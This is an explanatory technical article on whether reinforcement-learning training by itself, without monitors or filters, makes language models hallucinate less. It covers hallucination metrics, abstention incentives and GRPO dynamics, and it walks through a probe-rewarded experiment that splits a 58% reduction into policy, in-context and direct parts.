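# Whether training alone can make a language model hallucinate less, without monitors

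## What counts as a hallucination, and where a reduction can come from

A large language model is a program that writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers the program uses to compute those probabilities. A model can write fluently about subjects on which training gave it no reliable information, and much of what it then writes is wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". In its example, OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and the chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong.

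Developers can make such statements rarer through further training, instructions, web search, or a second program that checks the output. The last three work only while they are in place. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them without those measures gets only whatever reduction came from training.

Researchers often treat a language model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text so far. Training changes the policy, but a filter that deletes doubtful answers after the model has written them does not. The base model is the model as it stood before the training under study, and it may already have been trained in other ways. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) start from Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already tuned for conversation, and attribute only later changes to their own training.

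### Which claims count

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the prompt. A sentence can meet one standard and fail the other. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. It answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true but unfaithful to the passage. Research on trained caution mostly tests models on facts from memory, with no document to be faithful to, so it mostly applies the factuality standard.

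An unsupported claim is a checkable statement that a search for evidence fails to support. Researchers rely on searches because nobody can check millions of statements by hand. Prasad and colleagues use a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to extract every name, date, number, citation and other checkable assertion from an answer, search the web, and label each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Gemini does this twice, and any claim on which the two runs disagree is labeled "insufficient information". Of nearly five million claims by the base model, 65.5% were labeled supported, 22.9% not supported and 11.6% insufficient information.

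In that work, only "not supported" counts as a hallucination. Prasad and colleagues reuse the question set from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which also counts "insufficient information" as a hallucination. Under that broader definition, 34.5% of the same five million claims would be hallucinations, rather than 22.9%.

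An unsupported statement can also be true, since an obscure fact may not appear online, and a false statement can have plenty of support if the error is popular. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) goes furthest by classing even a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it. OpenAI's definition requires the statement to be false.

The labels contain mistakes. Obeso and colleagues had a person recheck 50 of theirs, and the person agreed with 84%. They also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Their labelling procedure caught 729 of these and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the items they had left untouched. For short questions with one right answer, many researchers compare the model's reply with a list of accepted answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, warn that a valid reply may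 be missing from the list. Such errors do limited harm to a before-and-after comparison if they affect both models equally, but they do more if training shifts the model towards claims that are easier or harder to grade.

### Where a reduction can come from

A reduction can come from changed weights. It can also come from the context, which is the text the model continues (the instructions, the question and the answer so far). An instruction to answer only when sure may reduce errors without changing the weights, but it may also do nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper that OpenAI's post announces, describes asking an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. The model gave three wrong dates in three attempts. Corrections are also part of the context. If a system inserts a retraction halfway through an answer, the model continues from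 text that includes it, and its later sentences may be more guarded.

Developers can also spend extra computation while the model runs. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N candidate outputs and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. Other systems use a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as likely falsehood from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. The simplest probe of Obeso and colleagues takes the activations h at a token, forms a weighted sum, and squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1:

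p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ is the squeezing function. A probe can serve as a monitor, which checks the output or the activations as the model runs and flags suspect claims. The system can then withhold the answer or have the model write an intervention, which is a correction or a retraction. Probes can also be used during training. Prasad and colleagues turn probe scores into the reward, and the resulting model can run without a probe.

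Search tools are the remaining source of a reduction, and they overlap with training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the models both to browse the web well and to make fewer errors from memory, and testing them with browsing on and off. Training a model to browse better changes its weights, but the benefit disappears when the model can't browse.

The way to isolate what training did by itself is a removal test: take away every aid, let the base model and the trained model answer the same questions, and count again with the same grader. Prasad and colleagues write the result as

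policy reduction = 1 − G(trained) / G(base)

where G is the average number of unsupported claims per answer, with no intervention in the text. Suppose a base model makes 20 unsupported claims per answer, and the trained model with its monitor and corrections leaves 8 standing. The headline is a 60% reduction. If the trained model on its own makes 15, the policy reduction is 25%, and the other 35 points depend on the equipment. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a plain-language account by the company behind the experiment, describes the trained model as "inherently more cautious about unsupported claims". The experiment does split its total reduction in this way, but the formula cannot establish caution. G would also fall if the model had learned more facts, or if it wrote shorter answers.

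A strict removal test takes away every aid, including instructions in the prompt. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions, gives models no tools or documents. But its prompt includes an instruction to answer only if confident and a statement that abstaining (declining to answer, for example with "I don't know") is better than a wrong answer. A model that abstains only when given such an instruction would do well on this benchmark and fail the strict test. Long reasoning before an answer is a borderline case, because the model produces it from its own weights but it takes extra computation. It is sensible to allow both models the same amount.

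### What "hallucination rate" measures

Take N questions, each with one right answer. The model gets C right and E wrong and abstains on A, so that N = C + E + A. Authors use "hallucination rate" for at least four different fractions:

- wrong answers over all questions, E / N;
- wrong answers over answers given, E / (C + E);
- wrong answers over questions not answered correctly, E / (E + A);
- in long answers, unsupported claims over all claims.

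OpenAI uses E / N for SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions. Jackson and colleagues use E / (E + A), with partly correct answers added to the denominator. The choice greatly affects how large a reduction looks. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. OpenAI reports 22%, 26% and 52% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 75% to 26%. As a share of answers given, they fell only from 76% to 54%, so the newer model was still wrong more often than right when it answered. As a share of questions not answered correctly, they fell from 99% to 33%.

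A model can lower its share of unsupported claims without removing any of them, by adding safe truisms. If an answer has 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims, adding 50 truisms cuts the unsupported share from 20% to 10%. Prasad and colleagues count unsupported claims per answer, which prevents padding from improving the score, but a model can still lower the count by writing shorter answers, since these usually contain fewer unsupported claims.

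Developers do not always distinguish between the fractions. OpenAI reports that, with browsing on, gpt-5-thinking's share of incorrect claims was 65% lower than that of its predecessor, o3, and that it gave 78% fewer responses containing a major error. On SimpleQA without the web, the hallucination rate fell from 46% to 40%. Sometimes readers cannot tell what a rate covers. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complain that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-6 Astra barely describes its internal hallucination benchmark and omits the number of test items.

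Any single score has to assign a value to "I don't know". As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, accuracy over all questions treats an abstention like a wrong answer, E / N treats it like a right one, and accuracy minus E / N places it halfway between. They compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has the lower E / N (0.05% against 8%), but the second has the higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%). Neither score shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its surest answers.

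The standard remedy is to report two numbers together:

coverage = (C + E) / N

selective risk = E / (C + E)

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A model that always abstains has zero coverage, and Terven and colleagues note that its selective risk is undefined.

### Knowledge, caution and discrimination in one example

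In a hypothetical example, a base model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. Three training runs each cut the wrong answers from 40 to 20 with no aids in use, so all three resulting models pass the removal test with the same score. The first run produces a better-informed model, which has learned 20 more facts. The second produces a random abstainer, which has learned nothing about the subject and declines half of all questions regardless of content, removing 20 wrong answers and 30 right ones. The third produces a selective abstainer, which declines 20 questions, all of which it would have got wrong.

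| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Wrong / all questions | Selective risk | Wrong / not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Better-informed model | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Random abstainer | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50% | 20% | 40% | 29% |
| Selective abstainer | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 20% | 25% | 50% |

Wrong answers as a share of all questions cannot distinguish between a better-informed model, a model that abstains selectively, and a model that abstains at random. Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly ranks the random abstainer first and shows no improvement in the better-informed model, which still guesses whenever it lacks the answer. Selective risk, the error rate among attempted answers, shows that the random abstainer's answers are exactly as unreliable as the base model's,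 but it cannot by itself distinguish better knowledge from selective abstention.

Caution is a lower readiness to assert something. Both abstainers have become more cautious, the random one more so. Discrimination is how well that caution is concentrated on false claims rather than spread over claims in general. All 20 of the selective abstainer's refusals replaced a wrong answer, compared with 20 of the random abstainer's 50 refusals. That 40% matches the base model's error rate, as random refusals will on average.

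Zhang and colleagues turn this into an exact formula. Let c be coverage, r₀ the base model's share of wrong answers when it answers everything, and g the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones. Let d be the share of abstentions that fall on questions the base model got wrong. Then

selective risk = r₀ / c − g / (cN) − d (1 − c) / c

The g term reflects better answering, and d measures discrimination. For the better-informed model, the formula gives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The random abstainer gets 0.4/0.5 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the selective abstainer gets 0.4/0.8 − 0.25 = 0.25, as in the table.

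Values of d can be compared fairly only at equal coverage. If a model had 40 wrong answers on 100 questions and now declines 50 of them, it must decline at least 10 that it had right, so its d cannot exceed 80% however well it chooses. At this coverage of 50%, a perfect chooser would give 50 right answers and no wrong ones, while the random abstainer would give 30 right and 20 wrong.

Models seldom abstain outright in long answers, but they may leave out a date, add a hedge, or write "in the early nineteenth century" instead of naming a year. The same arithmetic applies to claims. If an answer goes from 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims to 20 and 5, the model could have halved its unsupported claims just by being more cautious about every claim. To cut the unsupported claims to 5 while keeping all 40 supported ones, it must have either become better at telling which claims to leave out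 or gained new knowledge. Prasad and colleagues therefore also compared how many claims their model made before and after training.

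## What reward theory predicts about learned caution

How a training run scores answers largely determines which of these models it produces. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a grader gives each one a number (the reward), and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The usual grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. Under that rule, an answer with probability q of being right scores q on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right does better than abstaining. OpenAI proves that abstaining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

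Most of the tests developers use to judge their models work the same way. OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gives some. Benchmarks affect training indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This precaution cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who ranked models by accuracy would have rejected it. But on a score that subtracts a point for each error, it raised GPT-5's average from 0.05 to 0.28 per question.

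### Whether hallucination is avoidable

OpenAI's argument has a part about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It compares writing a valid statement with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model can do the sorting, by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability, and a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

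error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so V/E is small. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and the share of real text they make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could imitate the text better by rescaling its probabilities. Nobody can work out an unlisted birthday from a pattern, so the sorting error on birthdays stays high, and the writing error must be high too. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. That holds even if the text has no mistakes and includes many examples of people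 saying "I don't know".

The bound allows a model to hallucinate less if δ grows. OpenAI gives the example of a program that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in this sense because it says "I don't know" far more often than ordinary text does. Later training can move a model in that direction because it no longer has to make the model imitate the text. OpenAI therefore concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for "base models", meaning models fresh from pretraining. In its summary for general readers, OpenAI adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can abstain on those.

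So this theory doesn't require a monitor. But the database example is a weak proof that a model can avoid hallucinating, because the program is so limited. OpenAI also cites theoretical work by others showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to cover all the valid ones. A model can avoid hallucinating entirely if it gives up some coverage, and the practical question is how much a trained model has to give up.

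### When an answer is worth giving

The classic remedy is to charge for mistakes. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, exactly when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 3 it needs more than 75%. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average in the first case and 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 in the second. The statistician C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970, for machines that recognise patterns and may decline to classify one. It also works backwards: a developer who wants a threshold t sets the penalty at t/(1 − t), which gives 9 for a threshold of 90%. (OpenAI's 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. Kalai and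 colleagues give the correct figure, 3.)

Suppose the base model from the earlier example, which gets 60 answers right and 40 wrong, faces three kinds of question. It has a 90% chance of being right on 40 of them, a 60% chance on 30 and a 20% chance on the other 30. A model with access to these chances that followed the rule would do as follows.

| Penalty λ | Answers if q exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk | Average reward | Average reward if it answered everything |
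|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 16 | 30 | 23% | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | 36 | 4 | 60 | 10% | 0.24 | −0.60 |

The penalty sets how cautious the model is, but the model can direct that caution at the right questions only if it can tell the three sorts apart. A model that knew only its overall success rate of 60% would answer everything at λ = 1 and nothing at λ = 3, and both choices would be correct given what it knew. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that followed the rule perfectly would have an accuracy of at least λ/(1 + λ) on the questions it answered. The paper describes this as idealised behaviour, not a guarantee, because a trained model may misjudge its chances or fail to learn the rule.

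Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question, so that one model can guess in a quiz and hold back elsewhere. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four of their models scored below zero without the answer-twice precaution, so abstaining every time would have scored higher. Caution that depends on a stated penalty would also fail a strict removal test, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary users rarely specify a confidence threshold.

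### Why the right incentive may produce no signal

The rule describes what a model should do to earn the most reward. Training reaches that behavior, if at all, through small steps based on the responses the model happens to write. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of n responses to the same question. The program computes each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. It then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

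Terven and colleagues use a reward that makes one weakness of this procedure easy to see. It pays for a correct response and levies a constant charge τ on every answer, right or wrong:

R = c − τa

Here c is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 for an answer and 0 for an abstention. With τ = λ/(1 + λ), this is the earlier reward divided by 1 + λ, so it sets the same threshold. Now suppose that all n responses are answers, so that a = 1 throughout. Writing c̄ for the share that are correct, the advantage of response i is

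(cᵢ − τ) − (c̄ − τ) = cᵢ − c̄

The τ term cancels out. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, whether τ is 0.5 or 0.9. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even though it ought to abstain on such questions. Under the original reward, the same algebra gives (1 + λ)(cᵢ − c̄). A higher penalty then pushes the model harder from wrong answers towards right ones, but it still cannot favour abstention when none of the sampled answers abstains.

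Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the average advantages for mixed groups. In terms of the penalty reward, let m = (1 + λ)q − λ be the average reward for answering, and let k of the n responses be abstentions. Then

average advantage of an answer = (k/n) × m

average advantage of an abstention = −((n − k)/n) × m

When m is negative, every mixed group favours abstention, as it should. When k = 0, the first line is zero because of the same cancellation. A model that abstains 1% of the time will produce at least one abstention in only about 8% of groups of eight, and one that abstains 0.1% of the time will do so in less than 1%. If a model never abstains, the penalty cannot reinforce abstention until something else, such as a prompt that offers the option, leads the model to try it. Terven and colleagues got mixed results in their own reinforcement-learning runs. They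 mention the cancellation as one difficulty but do not claim that it caused those results.

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes more of the penalty. In a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, the rewards at λ = 1 are −1 and 0, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. At λ = 9 the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the advantages are the same. He and colleagues show that the penalty's size cancels out in this way in every group with only two distinct rewards. It affects the advantages only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and such groups were rare in their training runs and became rarer.

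They use this to explain why an earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed. It put a confidence target in the prompt and set the penalty to match, but the model abstained about equally often whatever the target. He and colleagues dropped the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep training stable. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstentions rose from about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but its accuracy at the highest target was still well below the 90% requested.

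### How caution can run away

The same formulas show that a model that always abstains also has nothing to learn from, because k = n and all the rewards are zero. Developers usually expect a KL penalty to keep the model from getting stuck there. It penalizes the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities, so if the base model answers most questions, the penalty should pull the model back toward answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that this pull can fade along with the reward signal.

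In their analysis, the model answers with probability P = σ(v), where v is a number that the model computes from the question and σ is the same squeezing function as in the probe. If v₀ is the value in the base model and β the strength of the KL penalty, the push that training exerts on v is

P(1 − P) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The first term in the square brackets is the incentive from the reward, and the second is the pull back to the base model. Both are multiplied by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 at 0.01%. Neither term can therefore change the model much once it rarely answers. The total KL penalty for never answering is also small. For a base model that answers 88% of questions, the KL is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, and with a typical β of 0.001 that lowers the reward by 0.002.

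This alone would be harmless if the model treated every question separately, since v would then fall only where abstaining was correct. Che and colleagues show that a model with a separate adjustable number for each question ends up following Chow's rule, provided β is small. In a real model the questions share weights. If answering everything would lose reward on average, the many questions where abstaining is correct can also lower v on the questions the model knows. In the table above, that condition holds at λ = 3, where answering everything earns −0.60, but not at λ = 1. Under the "collapse law", such a model's average reward starts negative and rises towards the zero earned by abstaining, with the remaining loss shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t after t units of training time. A developer watching the reward curve would see steady improvement while coverage disappeared.

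Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions built to meet the condition. They made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, which let them read off P exactly. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, the median P fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is good evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. The method did not divide by the standard deviation, so that step cannot have caused the drop.

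The silence need not be permanent. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed by step 10 and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, after which the median P returned to 1.0. The theory allows for such escapes but predicts that they come very late. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in free text, so it is unclear how far the result carries over to them. TruthRL, a method that rewards caution with λ = 1, did not lead to blanket refusal. Che and colleagues see no conflict with their result, because TruthRL's training questions may well not have met the condition.

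They propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence. Training rewards correct answers and accurate confidence, and the system withholds low-confidence answers once the model is in use. In the 1.5B model, this raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. But the withholding is a filter, so only the accuracy gain would count towards the policy reduction.

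### A test on school mathematics

Bottman and Oblomkov asked whether one measurement made before training can predict which way a model will go. If p is the base model's success rate when it answers, then answering and abstaining earn the same on average at the critical penalty

λ* = p / (1 − p)

which is Chow's rule solved for λ. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, with a prompt that invited the model to write "I don't know" if it was not sure. The model solved 70.1% of the training problems it attempted, so λ* was 2.34. They then trained it for 100 steps at penalties on both sides of that value, with groups of eight responses and no division by the standard deviation. Before training, it abstained on 2% of 500 held-out problems.

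| Penalty | Multiple of λ* | Success rate at which answering pays | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1/4 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

The outcomes far from the critical penalty match the prediction. In the run just above it, however, the model unexpectedly kept answering, even though abstaining initially earned more reward. Bottman and Oblomkov's explanation is that practice improved the model's answers before the penalty could eliminate them. Within 40 steps, its success rate on the training problems it answered had passed the 75% needed for answering to earn more than abstaining. Skipping hard problems could also have raised that rate, but it rose to 79% at the lowest penalty too, where the model skipped hardly any. At four times the critical penalty, success rates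 reached only 80% and 77%, short of the required 90%, and the model stopped answering.

The explanation is plausible but rests on one run. In their main experiments on logic puzzles, the researchers compared a reward for verified success with a lottery that initially gave the same average reward. Below the threshold, some runs with verified rewards recovered, but every lottery run collapsed. They did not run that comparison on the maths problems. A run of 100 steps is also too short to rule out a late escape from silence like the one Che and colleagues saw after thousands of steps.

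The model's choice of which problems to abstain on fits Chow's rule less well. Bottman and Oblomkov sampled the base model eight times on each held-out problem to roughly estimate its success rate. In the run just above λ*, the trained model abstained on 11% of the problems it had originally solved at most five times out of eight, and on 1% of the rest. It therefore abstained mainly on problems it was likely to get wrong, though it still attempted most of those. In the runs below λ*, the model kept answering most of the problems on which its original success rate was low enough that abstaining would have earned more reward on average. At four times λ*, it abstained even on every problem it had originally solved all eight times. Under Chow's rule, applied problem by problem, it would have kept answering those.

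## An experiment that divides one reduction into three parts

A long answer about a court case or a scientist's life makes dozens of checkable claims but, unlike a school maths problem, has no answer key. Checking every claim with a large model and web search is too slow and expensive for a full training run, so Prasad and colleagues built their reward from probes that read the model's own activations. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), where a feature is a property that a probe can read from those activations. The complete system cut unsupported claims on held-out questions by 58%. With the probes and corrections removed, the trained model made 10% fewer unsupported claims than the base model.

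### Finding the doubtful claims

The questions came from LongFact++, a set built to draw out long factual answers. One is about the technical specifications of the engines of the F-22, an American fighter jet. The researchers added a request for as many specific details as possible, which pushed the model to state names, dates and numbers. Gemma wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 questions. The answers averaged about 65 checkable claims, of which Gemini labeled about 15 unsupported.

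The researchers used these labels to train two probes on the unmodified Gemma. The localization probe uses the activations at layer 20 of 48 to predict whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it, which divides the answer into individual claims. The classification probe then uses the activations across a whole claim, at layers 20 and 30, to estimate the probability that the claim is unsupported. The system flags the claim if the estimate is 0.7 or higher. Given one unsupported claim and one other claim from the validation questions, the classification probe scores the unsupported one higher 94% of the time.

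Prasad and colleagues offer some possible reasons why a model can produce a false claim even when its activations contain a warning sign. The model may not clearly classify the task as factual, since people also ask it for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers because checking them was too hard. The part of the network that checks a fact may also be poorly connected to the part that produces the claim. The researchers have not tested which of these explanations is right.

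### Asking the model to check a claim

When the second probe flags a claim, the system opens a separate context and asks the model to act as a fact-checker reading a student's answer, telling it that another grader has flagged one claim as possibly false. The model has no web access. It should maintain the claim only if it is certain the claim is true, correct it only if it knows the right information, and retract it if it is unsure. It then writes the intervention, a short continuation in the voice of the original answer that often begins with a phrase such as "actually, let me check that".

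In one case, the model had cited a 2018 article in *Advanced Materials* that does not exist. Its intervention said that the model was not familiar with the paper and advised the reader to check the citation. Gemini graded this as a correct retraction. In another case, the model had listed a 1984 book called *Machine learning* by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The intervention said that no such book existed and that Valiant had published this work in research papers. Gemini graded this as a successful correction.

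The base model handled unsupported claims poorly. When given all 1.14 million claims that Gemini had labeled unsupported, it stood by 39.5%, tried to correct 47.7% and retracted 12.8%. Of the corrections that Gemini graded, just 14.7% fixed the error without adding a new one, and 72.9% failed to address it. Retractions went better, with 69.4% withdrawing the right thing. The model therefore attempted corrections, which are harder than retractions, far more often than its knowledge justified.

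Gemini's grades became the training data for two more probes. One estimates the probability that a correction fixed the error, and the other estimates the probability that a retraction withdrew the right thing. These probes supply the reward.

### What earns a reward

In each batch, the model answers 32 questions 16 times each. The system selects 1,024 flagged claims from those answers, and the model writes 32 interventions for each claim, or 32,768 in all. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each intervention's reward, as in GRPO, but divides the result by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This avoids the cancellation that He and colleagues identified.

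A frozen copy of the base model first checks the form of each intervention. Illegible, badly formatted or overlong text receives a reward of −0.2. The reward is 0 if the intervention is too vague, mentions "the student" and so gives away the setup, or doesn't match the action the model announced. For a correction that passes these checks, the reward is the probability that the correction probe assigns to it, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. If the replacement is less specific than the original claim, the reward cannot exceed 0.65.

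Retractions are easier to learn than corrections, so the researchers pay less for them:

retraction reward = 0.65 × (probe's probability − μ)

The term in brackets is also kept between 0.1 and 0.95. The penalty μ starts at zero, rises when more than 40% of the corrections and retractions are retractions, and falls when fewer are. If μ is 0.1 and the probe gives a retraction a 90% chance of being right, the retraction's reward is 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. A specific correction then gets a higher reward only if its own probability of being right is above 52%. The choice between correcting and retracting resembles the choice between answering and abstaining in Chow's rule. The reward rules give no reward for standing by a claim.

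The probes made this affordable. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818 and would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much, with Gemini and web search. They also tried training without the probes in two early experiments, which they did not repeat under the conditions of the final one. In one, they trained a model on Gemma's written grades of interventions. The model hallucinated more than before. They attribute this to grades that did not reliably separate good interventions from bad ones. In the other, they fine-tuned Gemma directly on the data they had collected for the correction probe. After 1,000 to 3,000 steps, the share of errors fixed had risen by only about 2–4%.

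### Where the training signal falls

The reward applies only to the interventions. A training sequence averages about 3,500 tokens, and the intervention at the end averages about 180, or 5%. The rest is context, including the answer the model wrote earlier. The paper distinguishes trainable from non-trainable tokens but doesn't specify which are which. The trainable tokens are almost certainly those of the interventions, because every reward and every comparison within a group applies to an intervention.

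Any change in the model's ordinary writing is therefore a side effect. Training never rewarded the model for leaving out a doubtful date or choosing a safer claim in its first draft. It trained the model to respond to flagged claims, under a prompt to act as a fact-checker. The policy reduction measures how far this training carried over to ordinary questions, without flags or the fact-checker prompt. Some carry-over is unsurprising, since the same weights produce both kinds of text, but the reward did not guarantee it.

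The reward probes read the frozen base model's activations as it processes the intervention. The model in training can therefore raise its score only by writing different text, not by altering its own activations.

### How the researchers measured the result

The test had 999 LongFact++ questions that were not used in training, divided almost equally among biography, medicine, law and academic citations. The mixture differed somewhat from that of the training questions, of which only 5% were about citations. The researchers ran the test in two ways.

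In the first, the system records the interventions separately and leaves the answer untouched, so Gemini checks only what the model writes on its own. In the second, the system scans the answer from the start until it reaches a flagged claim, inserts the model's correction or retraction directly after it, and has the model continue from there. It then scans the new text and repeats the process up to 30 times. If the model maintains the claim, the system inserts nothing.

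Gemini then extracts and checks the claims in each answer, using the same procedure as for the training labels. It also decides which of the probes' flags were right and grades the interventions. Because Gemini also provided the probes' labels, some of the measured improvement could reflect a better fit to Gemini's judgments. The researchers repeated each measurement with three random seeds. Goodfire has published some of the answers in an online viewer, where readers can compare the model before and after training and open each flagged claim.

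The monitor misses many unsupported claims. It caught 61% of those in the trained model's answers without interventions, and 88% of its flags were correct. When the system inserted interventions, these figures were 56% and 85%.

### Working out the three parts

The policy reduction is again 1 − G(trained) / G(base), where G is the average number of unsupported claims per answer. Let G(inserted) be that number for the trained model with interventions in its text. The other two parts are

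in-context reduction = (1 − G(inserted) / G(trained)) × (1 − policy reduction)

direct reduction = (D / G(trained)) × (1 − policy reduction)

D is the net number of unsupported claims that the interventions resolve per answer:

D = C(F + R) − W(1 − S)

C is the number of unsupported claims the monitor catches in an answer. F is the share of these that the model fixes, and R is the share it correctly retracts. W is the number of claims the monitor flags by mistake, and S is the share of those that the model stands by. The second term therefore subtracts a point for every true claim the model retracts.

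The factor (1 − policy reduction) equals G(trained) / G(base). It converts a share of the trained model's unsupported claims into a share of the base model's, so the three parts add up to the total. The paper's formula for in-context reduction is missing the first pair of brackets. Without them, the formula gives 45% and the parts add up to 68%. With them, it gives the 35% that the paper reports.

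Averaged over the three seeds, the base model makes 17.53 unsupported claims per answer and the trained model makes 15.78:

policy reduction = 1 − 15.78 / 17.53 = 10.0%

The trained model makes 9.57 with interventions in the text. This figure comes from the strongest version of the system, which uses best-of-32 sampling and considers only candidates with the most common action.

in-context reduction = (1 − 9.57 / 15.78) × 0.900 = 35.4%

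A flagged claim stays in the answer, followed by its correction, so the 9.57 includes claims that the model later fixes or retracts. The monitor catches 5.36 of the 9.57. The model fixes 21.9% of these and correctly retracts 36.0%, or 3.10 claims in total. It also retracts all of the 0.90 claims that the monitor flagged by mistake.

D = 3.10 − 0.90 = 2.20

direct reduction = (2.20 / 15.78) × 0.900 = 12.5%

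| | Unsupported claims per answer | Fall from the row above | Share of the base model's 17.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17.53 | | |
| Trained model alone | 15.78 | 1.8 | 10.0% (policy) |
| Trained model with interventions inserted | 9.57 | 6.2 | 35.4% (in-context) |
| After subtracting the claims that interventions resolve | 7.37 | 2.2 | 12.5% (direct) |

The three parts total 58%, leaving 42% of the original number. Only the 10% reduction remains in the removal test. It is small but looks dependable, at least for this set of questions. The base model's average ranged from 17.46 to 17.62 across the three seeds, and the trained model's from 15.65 to 15.87.

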